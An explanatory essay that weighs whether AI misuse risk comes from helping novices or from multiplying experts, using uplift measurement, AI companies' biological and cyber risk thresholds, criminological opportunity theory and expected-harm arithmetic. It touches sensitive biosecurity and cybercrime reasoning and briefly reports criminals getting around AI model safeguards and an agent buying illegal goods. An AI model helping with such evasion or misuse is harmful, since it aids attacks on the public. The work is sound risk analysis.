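# Does AI misuse risk come from empowering novices or multiplying experts?

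## What is the disagreement about novices and experts?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, for example to defraud or abuse people, break into computer systems or build weapons. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about which attackers AI helps. Some think it enables people who lacked the skill to carry out attacks, while others think it mostly makes people who were already dangerous more capable. The answer affects what companies test their models for and which defences are worth paying for.

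Without AI, a person who has never worked in a laboratory and wants to make something dangerous in one would probably fail at an early step or give up. An AI lets them ask for an explanation, describe what went wrong and ask again. If the help is good enough, it increases the number of people capable of an attack.

The other case is a team of experts who use AI to work faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an account of a roughly similar test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Teams had 16 hours to work on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, and a team of specialists in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) wrote the highest-rated report. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The reports had serious weaknesses, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Still, if the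 estimate is anywhere near right, AI let the same number of people produce several times their usual output.

### Actors and uplift

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field that an attack requires. An expert is a person or team already able to do most of what the attack requires, such as a PhD biologist, a professional hacker or a state weapons programme. A partly skilled actor has some relevant training but lacks a few specific things. An example is a web developer who understands how software works but has never attacked any. These terms are relative to a particular attack, so a professional hacker is a novice in virology.

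Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with AI over the same person's or a similar person's performance without it. "Without it" does not mean with nothing. Attackers already have textbooks, search engines, scientific papers and instructional videos, and a chatbot that repeats the first page of search results has given them very little. Researchers therefore compare people who have AI and the ordinary tools with people who have the ordinary tools alone. If a share $p_0$ of people complete a task with the internet, and a share $p_1$ complete it with the internet and AI, then

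$$\text{uplift} = p_1 - p_0.$$

Suppose 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed when they also have AI. AI then accounts for 5 of the 15 successes, an uplift of 5 percentage points.

Success rates are a poor measure of how much AI helps experts, though. Someone who would have succeeded anyway has no room to improve on $p_0$, even if AI cuts the work from weeks to days. Measuring hours saved or the quality of the result would show a gain that the success rate misses. A study's choice of measure can therefore partly determine which group appears to gain more.

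The ordinary tools now include AI, which also complicates the comparison. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, OpenAI measures one of its biological risk levels against the tools available in 2021. For the most advanced weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These fixed baselines capture everything that AI has added since. Comparing a new model with today's tools measures only what that model adds, so a company that released models in small steps could find almost no uplift each time while the total kept growing. But that comparison is the right one for judging whether withholding a particular model would make any difference.

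### Four effects inside one question

Asking whether AI helps novices or experts more runs together four effects, and a given model could have any of them without the others.

AI can increase the number of people able to attack. OpenAI warned of this in June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, calling it "novice uplift", in which models would let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. The size of this effect depends on how many of these people want to do harm and whether AI helps them past every step that would have stopped them.

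AI can also let existing attackers attack more often. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, that AI would raise the frequency and intensity of computer intrusions, mainly by improving methods already in use. Volume matters most where each attempt takes few resources. A fraud gang that can hold a thousand conversations instead of a hundred is a much bigger problem than before, but a group that needs only one successful weapon gains less from being able to make ten.

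The harm from a single attack can grow too. An attacker who finds a software flaw that nobody has yet fixed can reach victims who have installed every update. The NCSC expected this kind of gain to go to skilled actors who can adapt AI models or build their own. In biology, the corresponding worry is a new pathogen worse than any known one.

Lastly, skilled people can gain ability in fields next to their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's safety tests, describes an exercise in which five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, although the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed. No group worked without AI, so the exercise cannot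 show how much the model contributed to this result. The labels "novice" and "expert" are awkward here because the microbiologists were experts by training but close to novices at part of the task.

Ratings of uplift can blur these effects. Anthropic had outside experts score the same model from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). A score of 2 covers both saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields, so a team that does its usual work faster could give the model the same score as a team that can now attempt something new.

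Uplift for novices can also depend on experts gaining uplift first. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell AI hacking tools as a service, which would raise the abilities of novice criminals "from a low base".

### The distinction in companies' risk thresholds

AI companies have already had to write the distinction into their rules. Anthropic's policy (July 2026 version) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) both set capability levels that require stronger safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. In the table, CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological") are Anthropic's levels, and High and Critical are OpenAI's.

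| Level | Who gets the help | What AI makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining known chemical or biological weapons, and using them, with potentially catastrophic results |
| High, biology and chemistry | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
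| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or no human operator at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle automatically |
| High, cybersecurity | No particular actor | Removing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
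| Critical, cybersecurity | No particular actor | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance |

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology are very similar, and neither describes a complete beginner. A biology graduate would count as a novice under OpenAI's wording, but many such graduates already have some of the relevant skills. A model could give them the capability they lacked without helping a person who has no scientific training. So when a company reports that a model may provide novice uplift, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model could help a complete beginner.

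CB-2 has changed more. Until May 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams to produce weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, conceded that this wording, read literally, described many existing models, since they make such teams more productive in general. Anthropic then revised the threshold to match the danger it had in mind, and a model must now be able to stand in for scarce human expertise. Its example is a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and lacks only one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Anthropic also lowered the bar for harm to weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

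So CB-2 is an expert threshold that covers a capable team gaining a new ability, but not one that simply works faster. Anthropic can still worry about that faster work. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but also that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It released the public version, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains.

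In September Anthropic also treated a later model, Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In November Mowshowitz agreed with the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels differ in that they describe what the model can do and don't specify who is using it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level. Sixteen months earlier, the NCSC had thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain necessary. Astra comes close enough to that kind of automation to make the comparison between novices and experts less clear-cut. If a model needs no guidance at each step,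 much of the skill is in the model, and the user's training matters less than whether they can get access to it. OpenAI's levels may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

### The main positions

People who think novices matter most usually start from the fact that untrained people vastly outnumber trained ones, so even if very few people want to cause mass harm, more of them will be untrained. On this view, lack of skill has kept most of these people harmless, and the most dangerous model is one that makes training unnecessary.

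Those who worry more about experts reply that experts know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and often have the equipment already. They argue that experts will get something dangerous out of a model well before novices do, so a company that waits for novices to succeed in its tests will act too late. Anthropic has pointed to state biological and chemical weapons programmes that frontier models could accelerate. In 2025, the NCSC similarly expected only highly capable states to realise AI's full potential in advanced hacking operations in the near term.

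A third camp focuses on people who are partly skilled. AI advice can't supply everything a novice lacks and makes little difference to an expert, who lacks little, but it might give someone with a science degree and one or two specific gaps a real chance of success instead of certain failure. In a similar spirit, the post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that track how far AI reduces bottlenecks, the steps most likely to make a whole attempt fail.

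Sceptics doubt that AI adds much for anyone. They argue that experts already know most of what a model could tell them, and that novices fail for reasons that have little to do with information. Anthropic's own system card for Mythos Preview lists several hard-to-quantify obstacles between measured uplift and real danger: the difficulty of acquiring what an attack needs, the practical constraints on carrying it out, and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Sceptics believe these are the main barriers to an attack and that a better chatbot does not remove them.

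## What does research on criminal opportunity say about skill and tools?

The obstacles sceptics describe all make it harder for people who want to do harm to succeed. Criminologists have studied such obstacles since the 1970s, mostly in burglary, car theft and other common crimes. They found that the amount of crime depends on how easy it is to commit, as well as on how many people are inclined to commit it. A tool that makes crime easier could therefore increase it without making anyone more malicious. Whether the tool has more effect on beginners or on practised offenders depends on what had been stopping each group.

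### Routine activity theory

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply since the Second World War, even though Americans had become richer and better educated. Poverty could not easily explain the rise. Cohen and Felson argued that changes in daily life had created more opportunities for crime. More women went out to work and people spent more time away from home, so more houses stood empty during the day. Those houses also held more televisions and other goods that were valuable and light enough to carry off. Burglary could therefore have risen between 1947 and 1974 even if people had become no more inclined to steal.

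According to the theory, a crime needs a likely offender to meet a suitable target with no capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone or anything whose presence discourages or stops an offence. Most aren't police officers, and a neighbour who is at home in the afternoon is often enough. Cohen and Felson judged a target's suitability by its value, its inertia (how hard it is to move), its visibility and its accessibility, as Ife, Davies and colleagues explain in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019).

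Because a crime needs all three elements, crime can increase while the number of likely offenders stays the same. Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given to show how much the other two elements explained. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, later defended a similar simplification as a division of labour in which other researchers could study how people become ready to offend while they studied how to stop those who were already ready. They also thought that motives were hard to change and that criminology had focused on them too much.

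This simplification matters for AI misuse because a "likely offender" has to be able to commit the crime as well as want to. Cohen and Felson could give ability little attention because almost anyone can carry a television out of an empty house. Far fewer people can break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus, so the supply of likely offenders for those crimes depends on how many people have the skill, and AI might change that number.

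### Situational prevention

In the early 1970s, Ronald Clarke and his colleagues at Britain's Home Office began working to prevent crime by reducing opportunities for it. In *Opportunity makes the thief*, Clarke (2012) recalled that the approach was highly contentious because it made no attempt to change offenders. Critics claimed that it would only displace crime, with offenders going elsewhere or doing something else.

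This approach became known as situational prevention. It reduces crime by changing the immediate conditions that make crime easy, safe or rewarding. Cornish and Clarke sorted 25 techniques under five aims. The examples in the table come from Ife and colleagues.

| Aim | Everyday example | Online example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Physical security at a site | Automatic software updates and firewalls |
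| Raise the risk | Security cameras | Identity checks on money transfers |
| Reduce the reward | Apps that lock a stolen phone remotely | Backups, so that victims of ransomware (software that holds their files hostage) need not pay |
| Reduce provocation | Crowd control that keeps tempers down at venues | Quick removal of abusive posts |
| Remove excuses | Roadside speed signs | Clear rules that a website enforces |

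Cornish and Clarke added provocation to the list in reply to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that a situation can give someone a motive as well as a chance to act on it. They still thought effort, risk and reward mattered most, because these affect nearly every offender.

There is decent evidence that offenders respond to such measures. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026), a paper from a British policing think tank, attributes the large international falls in burglary and vehicle crime since the mid-1990s largely to better home and car security.

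The paper also proposes a change to the first aim that matters for novices. Cornish and Clarke wrote about effort, which matters to someone who could commit the crime but may decide it isn't worth the trouble. The Police Foundation prefers to talk about difficulty, which includes putting a crime beyond many people's ability. A good lock may persuade a burglar to try another house, but robbing a bank vault is so far beyond most burglars that they have never considered it. Situational prevention has been used much more to discourage capable people than to keep a crime beyond everyone else's ability.

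### Resources and crime scripts

Whether something is a criminal opportunity also depends on the offender's resources. An open third-floor window is no use to a burglar who can't climb and has no ladder. Ekblom and Tilley (2000) built their idea of the resourceful offender on this point in *Going equipped*, and argued that situational prevention must consider who has the resources to exploit an opportunity and how social and technical change spreads them.

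Tools, knowledge, skill, nerve and helpful contacts are all resources for committing crime, and some can stand in for others. The Police Foundation gives the example of "crime-as-a-service", in which criminals sell ransomware kits, templates for fraudulent emails and lists of people who are easy to fool. Beginners who buy these can commit crimes that would otherwise be too sophisticated for them. So novices could buy other people's skill long before chatbots could help them. An AI model may go further than a fixed kit because it can respond to the user's particular problem.

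Resources also affect which opportunities people notice. Cornish and Clarke point out that a window is either open or shut, but a person's skills, experience and involvement in crime determine whether they see it as an opportunity. An AI that explains a target's weaknesses could help a novice notice some of what an expert would, though the novice would still have trouble telling a good explanation from a bad one.

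Breaking an offence into steps helps show which resource matters. Criminologists call the sequence, from preparation to getting away, a crime script. Ekblom (2016) complained that research on situational prevention often treats crimes as "billiard-ball collisions", when even stealing belongings from an unattended car unfolds over time.

In the romance scam script that Ife and colleagues describe, the fraudster sets up a fake account on a dating service, picks a suitable victim, wins their trust and then asks for money. An AI that writes fluent, affectionate messages in any language would help greatly with the slow work of winning trust. It would help less with getting the money into an account the fraudster controls, particularly if a bank is checking transfers. If the payment is the bottleneck, better messages will increase the number of willing victims much more than the amount of money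 stolen.

The sceptics make the same kind of argument about biology. They say good planning advice helps only as far as someone can carry out the later steps, such as hands-on work in a wet lab.

### Where AI enters the account

Most obviously, AI could supply a missing resource, so that someone who wanted to commit a crime but didn't know how becomes able to commit it. The new ability creates an opportunity even though the target and its guardians haven't changed. This is how routine activity theory would describe novice uplift, and it depends on AI supplying the last missing resource. A person who lacks knowledge, equipment and nerve still can't commit the crime after gaining the knowledge.

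AI reduces the effort of an attack for people who already have every resource they need, so existing attackers can attack more often. Less effort could also tempt skilled people who have never bothered with crime, such as a programmer with a mild grudge against a former employer.

AI can help offenders find targets too. Ife and colleagues mention software that crawls websites to collect email addresses. A language model could read what this software collects and pick out the people most likely to fall for a particular story, which makes them more visible in Cohen and Felson's sense. AI's cheap labour also changes who is worth attacking. A human con artist won't spend three weeks charming someone who has $200 in the bank, but an automated conversation costs so little that the same person becomes a suitable target.

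Guardians gain from AI as well. Banks can use it to spot odd payments, websites to filter abuse, and software companies to find and fix flaws in their own software. Routine activity theory can't predict whether offenders or guardians gain more, since that depends on who adopts the tools faster and how good the tools are at each job.

Companies that provide AI models can act as guardians. Unlike a textbook publisher, a company that runs a chatbot can monitor conversations, refuse requests and ban users. An offender who asks the chatbot for help exposes the planning of the crime, which used to be private, to a guardian. Similar guardians already exist elsewhere online. The Police Foundation lists chatbots that approach users of pornography sites whose searches suggest an interest in child sexual abuse material, and direct them to support.

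An AI provider can act as a capable guardian only if it can recognise misuse. Fraud is hard to recognise because a request for a warm, persuasive letter looks much the same whether or not the writer is honest. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, has no such guardian once it is on the offender's computer.

### Opportunists and specialists

Situational prevention rests on rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh what they might gain against the effort and the risk. A simple version of this idea shows why opportunists and specialists should react differently to the same obstacle. Let $R$ be what success is worth to a person, $p$ the chance of success, $E$ the effort and $C$ the expected cost of getting caught. The person makes an attempt if

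$$pR - E - C > 0.$$

Suppose a successful fraud is worth 100 hours of work, an attempt takes 8 hours, and the risk of getting caught deters people as much as 1 more hour of work would. An opportunist with a 10 per cent chance of success is barely willing to try, because the expected net gain is $10 - 8 - 1 = 1$ hour. A security measure that adds 2 hours of effort would deter this person. A specialist with a 60 per cent chance has an expected net gain of $60 - 8 - 1 = 51$ hours, so the extra 2 hours would hardly matter.

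Now suppose AI raises both people's chances by 10 percentage points. Both gain the equivalent of 10 hours, but only the opportunist's decision changes. The attempt is now worth making even with the security measure in place, since $20 - 10 - 1 = 9$. The specialist was going to attack anyway and is now more likely to succeed. In this example, the only new attacker is the less skilled person, although the uplift is the same for both.

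If someone has no chance of success ($p = 0$), an attempt would be pointless even if AI cut the effort to nothing. Saving this person time makes a difference only if AI also raises their chance of success.

Specialists can also change their methods, which the calculation leaves out. When a security company blocks a server that sends spam, the owner can switch to a new address. Ife and colleagues describe such moves as effectively "free" compared with moving a criminal operation in the physical world, and some cybercriminals look for ways around the best defences. Cornish and Clarke expected their techniques to disrupt everyone from novices to professionals, but they aimed only to reduce offending by professionals, not to prevent it altogether. They described beginners as weakly motivated and "easily dissuaded".

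Beginners can be put off by their conscience as well as by the effort involved. Cornish and Clarke identified a large group of mostly law-abiding people, whom they called mundane offenders, who commit minor crimes when they can find an excuse. A reminder that something is wrong can be enough to stop them. A chatbot's refusal makes a crime harder and also reminds the user that it is a crime, so it may deter hesitant people more than the loss of help alone would. But Cornish and Clarke warned that petty or dictatorial rules can provoke even mundane offenders, and a chatbot that refuses harmless requests could have the same effect.

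All this concerns commitment rather than skill. The two often go together in theft, since people who keep stealing get better at it, but in AI misuse a person can have one without the other. A person with no scientific training who would willingly spend years trying to cause a mass killing has an enormous $R$ and a $p$ close to zero. Only lack of ability holds this person back, so extra effort and the threat of prison will do little to deter them once AI supplies the ability. A well-paid security engineer, by contrast, could rob a company but sees no reason to. This engineer has an expert's skill but only an opportunist's commitment, so a small obstacle might be enough to stop them.

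The theory predicts that small changes in difficulty will strongly affect weakly committed people, whatever their training, and that a missing resource matters most for determined people without skill. It therefore gives no general answer about novices and experts.

The account fits some kinds of misuse much better than others. Fraud resembles the crimes the account was developed to explain, with many targets, repeated attempts and a plain financial motive. A biological attack is rare, takes a long time to carry out and may have no financial motive. Even for burglary, which is far less varied than AI misuse, lessons from one place often don't apply in another. The Police Foundation notes that a carefully designed project reduced burglary in Kirkholt, a housing estate in northern England, but attempts to repeat its success elsewhere failed because burglary there had different causes.

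### Ideological violence

Critics object that people who kill for a cause don't weigh risks and rewards as thieves do. A terrorist who expects to die has little fear of arrest and may want revenge or publicity, which are hard to take away.

Cornish and Clarke's general answer to such objections is that people reason about how to achieve whatever goal they already have. Even someone with a fanatical goal has to choose a way of achieving it, and some ways are easier than others. Cornish and Clarke accept that people under strong emotion take shortcuts, and they offer their model as a useful simplification that doesn't describe every decision.

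Clarke and the criminologist Graeme Newman applied this reasoning to terrorism. Ife and colleagues summarise the result as a grid that pairs each of the five aims of situational prevention with each of four things terrorists need: targets, weapons, tools and conditions that make an attack easier. Each pair is a possible place to intervene. According to a companion list, terrorists are likely to prefer targets that are exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate in the attackers' eyes, destructible, occupied, near and easy. Near and easy targets would also appeal to burglars. Some railway stations now have bins with small openings and translucent sides, which make it harder to hide a bomb in them regardless of the bomber's beliefs.

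This reply is convincing about how attackers choose methods and targets, but less so about whether determined attackers will give up. In the calculation above, a very large $R$ outweighs any ordinary increase in effort or risk, so prevention would have to make success very unlikely. For ideological attackers, the theory therefore supports controlling tools and other resources more than it supports threatening punishment.

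Researchers can count thousands of car thefts before and after manufacturers fit better locks. Biological attacks are too rare for that kind of comparison, so the case for applying the theory to them rests mostly on analogy.

### Crime without a shared place

Another objection is that Cohen and Felson had in mind crimes in which the offender physically reaches the victim or the property. Online, an offender and a victim may be on different continents, and a fraudulent email can sit unread for days before it does any harm.

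Ife and colleagues reply that a network can bring offender and target together as a street does. Hackers can reach a computer only when something connects them to it, and harassers need their victims to come online. Several patterns in cybercrime look familiar from this point of view:

- Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are busiest during the day and quieter at night.
- People who use online banking, email or instant messaging are 50 per cent more likely to suffer identity theft.
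- Criminals break back into hacked websites twice as often if the owners run outdated versions of the WordPress publishing software.

The botnet pattern is weak evidence about offenders' choices, since a computer that is switched off can't send spam. People who bank online may also differ from others in ways that affect their risk. The WordPress figure is more persuasive because it concerns something owners can change. These patterns suggest that victims' habits and poor maintenance still matter when nobody has to travel.

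Ife and colleagues propose the "cyberplace", defined by its location, state and function, to make the comparison with physical crime more exact. Investigators could then look for risky websites and programs as police look for risky street corners. On this view, a chatbot on a company's servers is a place with a manager, but a downloaded copy of an open-weight model has none.

Distance kept particular offenders away from particular targets, but it also limited how many offenders could reach any one target and how many targets one offender could reach in a night. Online, capable attackers anywhere can exploit a flaw in a hospital's software. If AI makes more people capable, all of them can reach the same hospital at once.

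Many online crimes also have no single moment at which a guardian could step in. The Police Foundation mentions stalking, grooming and frauds that involve long periods of deception. Crime scripts suit these crimes better than the original three-part theory does, because they allow for prevention at any stage.

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool, and asks whether theories made for humans can explain crimes that arise when autonomous AI agents interact with one another. He adopts an existing distinction between crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. One example of a crime by AI is an agent that bought illegal goods online.

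Deliberate misuse is mostly crime committed *with* AI, and a human still chooses the goal, so the theory can still treat that person as the offender and the AI agent as a resource. But the agent changes what effort means. It doesn't get bored or lose its nerve halfway through, so obstacles that once wore people down may do little more than increase computing costs.

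## How do the number of attackers and their skill combine into risk?

*Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, a sceptical blog post, quotes an interview in which the philosopher Toby Ord said that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone bent on worldwide catastrophe grows "thousands or millions of times larger". But a novice in that pool also has to succeed, and their attack might do less damage than an expert's. Comparing the risk from novices and experts therefore means considering how many people in each group want to attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a successful attack would do.

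### Expected harm

Suppose that $n_i$ people of type $i$ intend an attack. Each has a chance $p_i$ of success, and a success does harm $h_i$ on average. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_i n_i \, p_i \, h_i .$$

An attack takes several steps, like the crime scripts in criminology, and failure at any of them ends it. If $q_{ik}$ is the chance of getting through step $k$, an attack with $N$ steps succeeds with probability

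$$p_i = q_{i1} \times q_{i2} \times \cdots \times q_{iN}.$$

An attacker must complete every step, so the chances of success at each step multiply, and the overall chance falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Someone with an even chance at each of ten steps will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A thousand such people are about as dangerous as one person who is sure to succeed, provided their attacks would do equal harm.

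AI can change any part of the formula. Helping novices raises $p_i$ for a group whose $n_i$ may be large, while helping someone design a worse pathogen raises $h_i$.

### Biohackers, postdocs and governments

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether biological risk comes mainly from the many actors with few resources or the handful of powerful ones. Their full title contrasts biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments, but their model places all actors on a single scale of power.

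They assumed that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. They also assumed that the chance of getting through a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle of the scale and levels off near certainty for the strongest. If $f(x)$ describes how common actors of power $x$ are, and $s(x)$ is their chance at each step, the number of successes to expect from them is proportional to

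$$f(x)\, s(x)^N .$$

As actors' power increases, their number, $f(x)$, falls and their chance of completing all $N$ steps of an attack, $s(x)^N$, rises. Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological event happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more common. But with fewer steps, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and a strong actor is three times as likely to get through any given step. If an attack takes seven steps, a strong actor is $3^7 = 2{,}187$ times as likely to complete it, so a successful attack is more likely to come from a strong actor despite their smaller numbers. With six steps the advantage is only $3^6 = 729$, and a successful attack is more likely to come from a weak actor. An AI that completed one of the seven steps for the user could therefore change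 who the likely attacker is, even if it gave no help with the other six.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) takes this point much further, but only for novel agents that could cause a global catastrophe. He argues that finding out whether such an agent would spread in the outside world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. In his view, only well-resourced actors who intend harm could manage it, and AI would not help them much because what they lack is real-world data. His argument supports Sandberg and Nelson's finding that powerful actors are the more likely source, although he presents it as a correction because he thinks they blamed weak actors for most of the danger.

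In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) studied a smaller disaster, in which one to five people create a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Many of the experts he interviewed did not think any single step would stop every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers, and removing one adds more risk when the others are weak. His disagreement with Montague is partly about which disaster to worry about. Righetti's attackers mostly work with known viruses, whereas Montague sets these aside because health authorities already know how to respond to a disease such as smallpox.

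### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with biology PhDs, and one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack. We would expect 300 novices and 0.2 experts with this intent, or one expert for every five such countries.

The attack has five steps. Novices have a 0.2 chance of getting through each. Experts have a 0.8 chance at four of them and a 0.1 chance at the fifth, which is their bottleneck. Without AI, the expected successes are

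$$300 \times 0.2^5 = 0.096 \quad \text{for novices}, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.008 \quad \text{for experts}.$$

Now AI raises the novices' chances at two steps to 0.6, and the experts' chance at their bottleneck to 0.5:

$$300 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.6^2 = 0.864 \quad \text{for novices}, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.041 \quad \text{for experts}.$$

Novices were already the greater risk, and AI widens the gap. But this depends on novices' chance of success at the three steps where AI doesn't help them. Suppose these steps involve hands-on laboratory work, and a novice's chance at each is 0.02 instead of 0.2.

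| Group | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.008 | 0.041 | 5 |
| Novices, other three steps at 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.864 | 9 |
| Novices, other three steps at 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 9 |

The novices' uplift is ninefold either way, because the steps AI doesn't affect cancel out of the ratio. But in the last row, novices are a much smaller risk than experts with or without AI, and AI adds more than 40 times as many expected successes among experts as among novices.

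So an uplift ratio can't show which group is more dangerous. A study that tested people only on the two steps where AI helps would find the same ninefold improvement in both cases. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how well novices do on the rest of the attack and how many of them would attempt it.

### Harm per success

So far the example treats every success as equally harmful. With AI, and with the novices' other steps at 0.2, novices produce about 21 times as many expected successes as experts, so they remain the greater risk unless an expert's success does more than about 21 times as much harm as a novice's. If a novice's attack would kill 100 people and an expert's 10,000, the expected deaths are about 86 from novices and 410 from experts, which makes experts the greater risk.

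Experts could plausibly do much more harm than novices with some weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* recounts that the Soviet biological weapons programme developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. A novice copying a known agent would not have these improvements.

With a contagious disease, the gap in harm between experts and novices may be much smaller. Montague compares COVID-19, which kills well under 1 per cent of those infected, with rabies, which kills nearly all of them. COVID-19 has killed far more people because it spreads so easily. Once a known virus is spreading, the skill of whoever released it matters much less. Righetti accordingly uses the same central figure for an epidemic, 2.5 million deaths, whichever of his attackers starts it. The case for ranking experts higher because they do more harm is therefore strongest for new pathogens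 and for weapons that don't spread by themselves, where the damage depends on the attacker's ability to deliver them.

### Uneven ability, second tries and teams

The example also gives all novices the same chance of success at each step and treats the steps as independent, but real people differ in ability. Suppose 30 of the 300 novices have a 0.8 chance at every step, while the other 270 have a chance of about 0.13. The average is still 0.2, but the expected number of successes without AI rises from 0.096 to almost 10, nearly all from those 30.

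The steps are no longer independent across the group, because somebody who completes one step is probably among the capable people and will probably complete the next. Multiplying group averages can therefore badly understate the risk from a large, mixed group. It also hides which members are dangerous. In practice, the 30 would probably include many partly skilled people, such as science graduates, whom a study might count as novices. Dependence between steps can also reduce risk, since a clumsy early step may attract attention that makes later ones harder.

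The example allows no retries either. If everyone gets a second try at each step, the unaided novices' expected successes rise from 0.096 to 1.8, and the experts' from 0.008 to 0.032. For novices, the second try helps more than AI did in the original example. But this assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A person who doesn't know why a step failed may fail again in the same way, and a chatbot might be good at explaining failures.

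Many attackers would also give up. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month trying, about a third would keep going for three months and 8 per cent for a year. He infers that to raise the success rate of science graduates substantially, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months, as well as the few who are very persistent.

A team can be more capable than any one member, because each member can take the steps they are best at. If the expert in the example found a partner with a 0.8 chance at the bottleneck, their chance of completing the attack without AI would rise eightfold, from 0.04 to 0.33, compared with a fivefold rise from AI. AI therefore helps most when experts can't recruit the person they need, the situation Anthropic's revised CB-2 threshold describes. Recruiting is also risky, since any new member might talk to the police.

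### Who intends harm

The assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to want to carry out an attack is hard to check because there have been few attacks. The two best-known cases of the past few decades both involved experts.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax, failed, and switched to the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

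In the weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and Senate offices. The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths, according to the Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026). The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a senior biodefence researcher for the US Army. Swiss life scientists who took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* described the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research up to that time.

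These cases show that some experts want to do this, but they are poor evidence that experts want it more than other people do. Even if only 0.2 such experts are expected at any one time, the chance that at least one exists is nearly one in five, so a single American case would not be very surprising. The cases are also subject to selection bias, because a person without training who wants to start an epidemic and gets nowhere may leave no trace, while one who succeeds becomes famous.

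The cases also differ in what AI might have added. If the suspicion about Ivins is right, he already had the expertise and access he needed. Aum had money, scientists and determination but still failed with biological weapons, so it is a much better example of a group that might have gained from expert advice. Its failure also shows that a graduate degree doesn't guarantee a 0.8 chance of success at most steps.

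Righetti does not assume equal intent. His estimates cover people who could afford the equipment. He compares the present with a hypothetical future AI that enables 10 per cent more science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory and also helps with planning an attack. Arrows in the table show the change this AI would bring. The last column is the product of his central estimates and leaves out the chance that something outside the laboratory stops the attacker.

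| Group | People worldwide | Would try in a given year, per million | Could make a known virus | Expected laboratory successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 0.3 | 20% → 40% | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or maths | 20 million | 0.03 → 0.06 | 1% → 11% | 0.006 → 0.13 |
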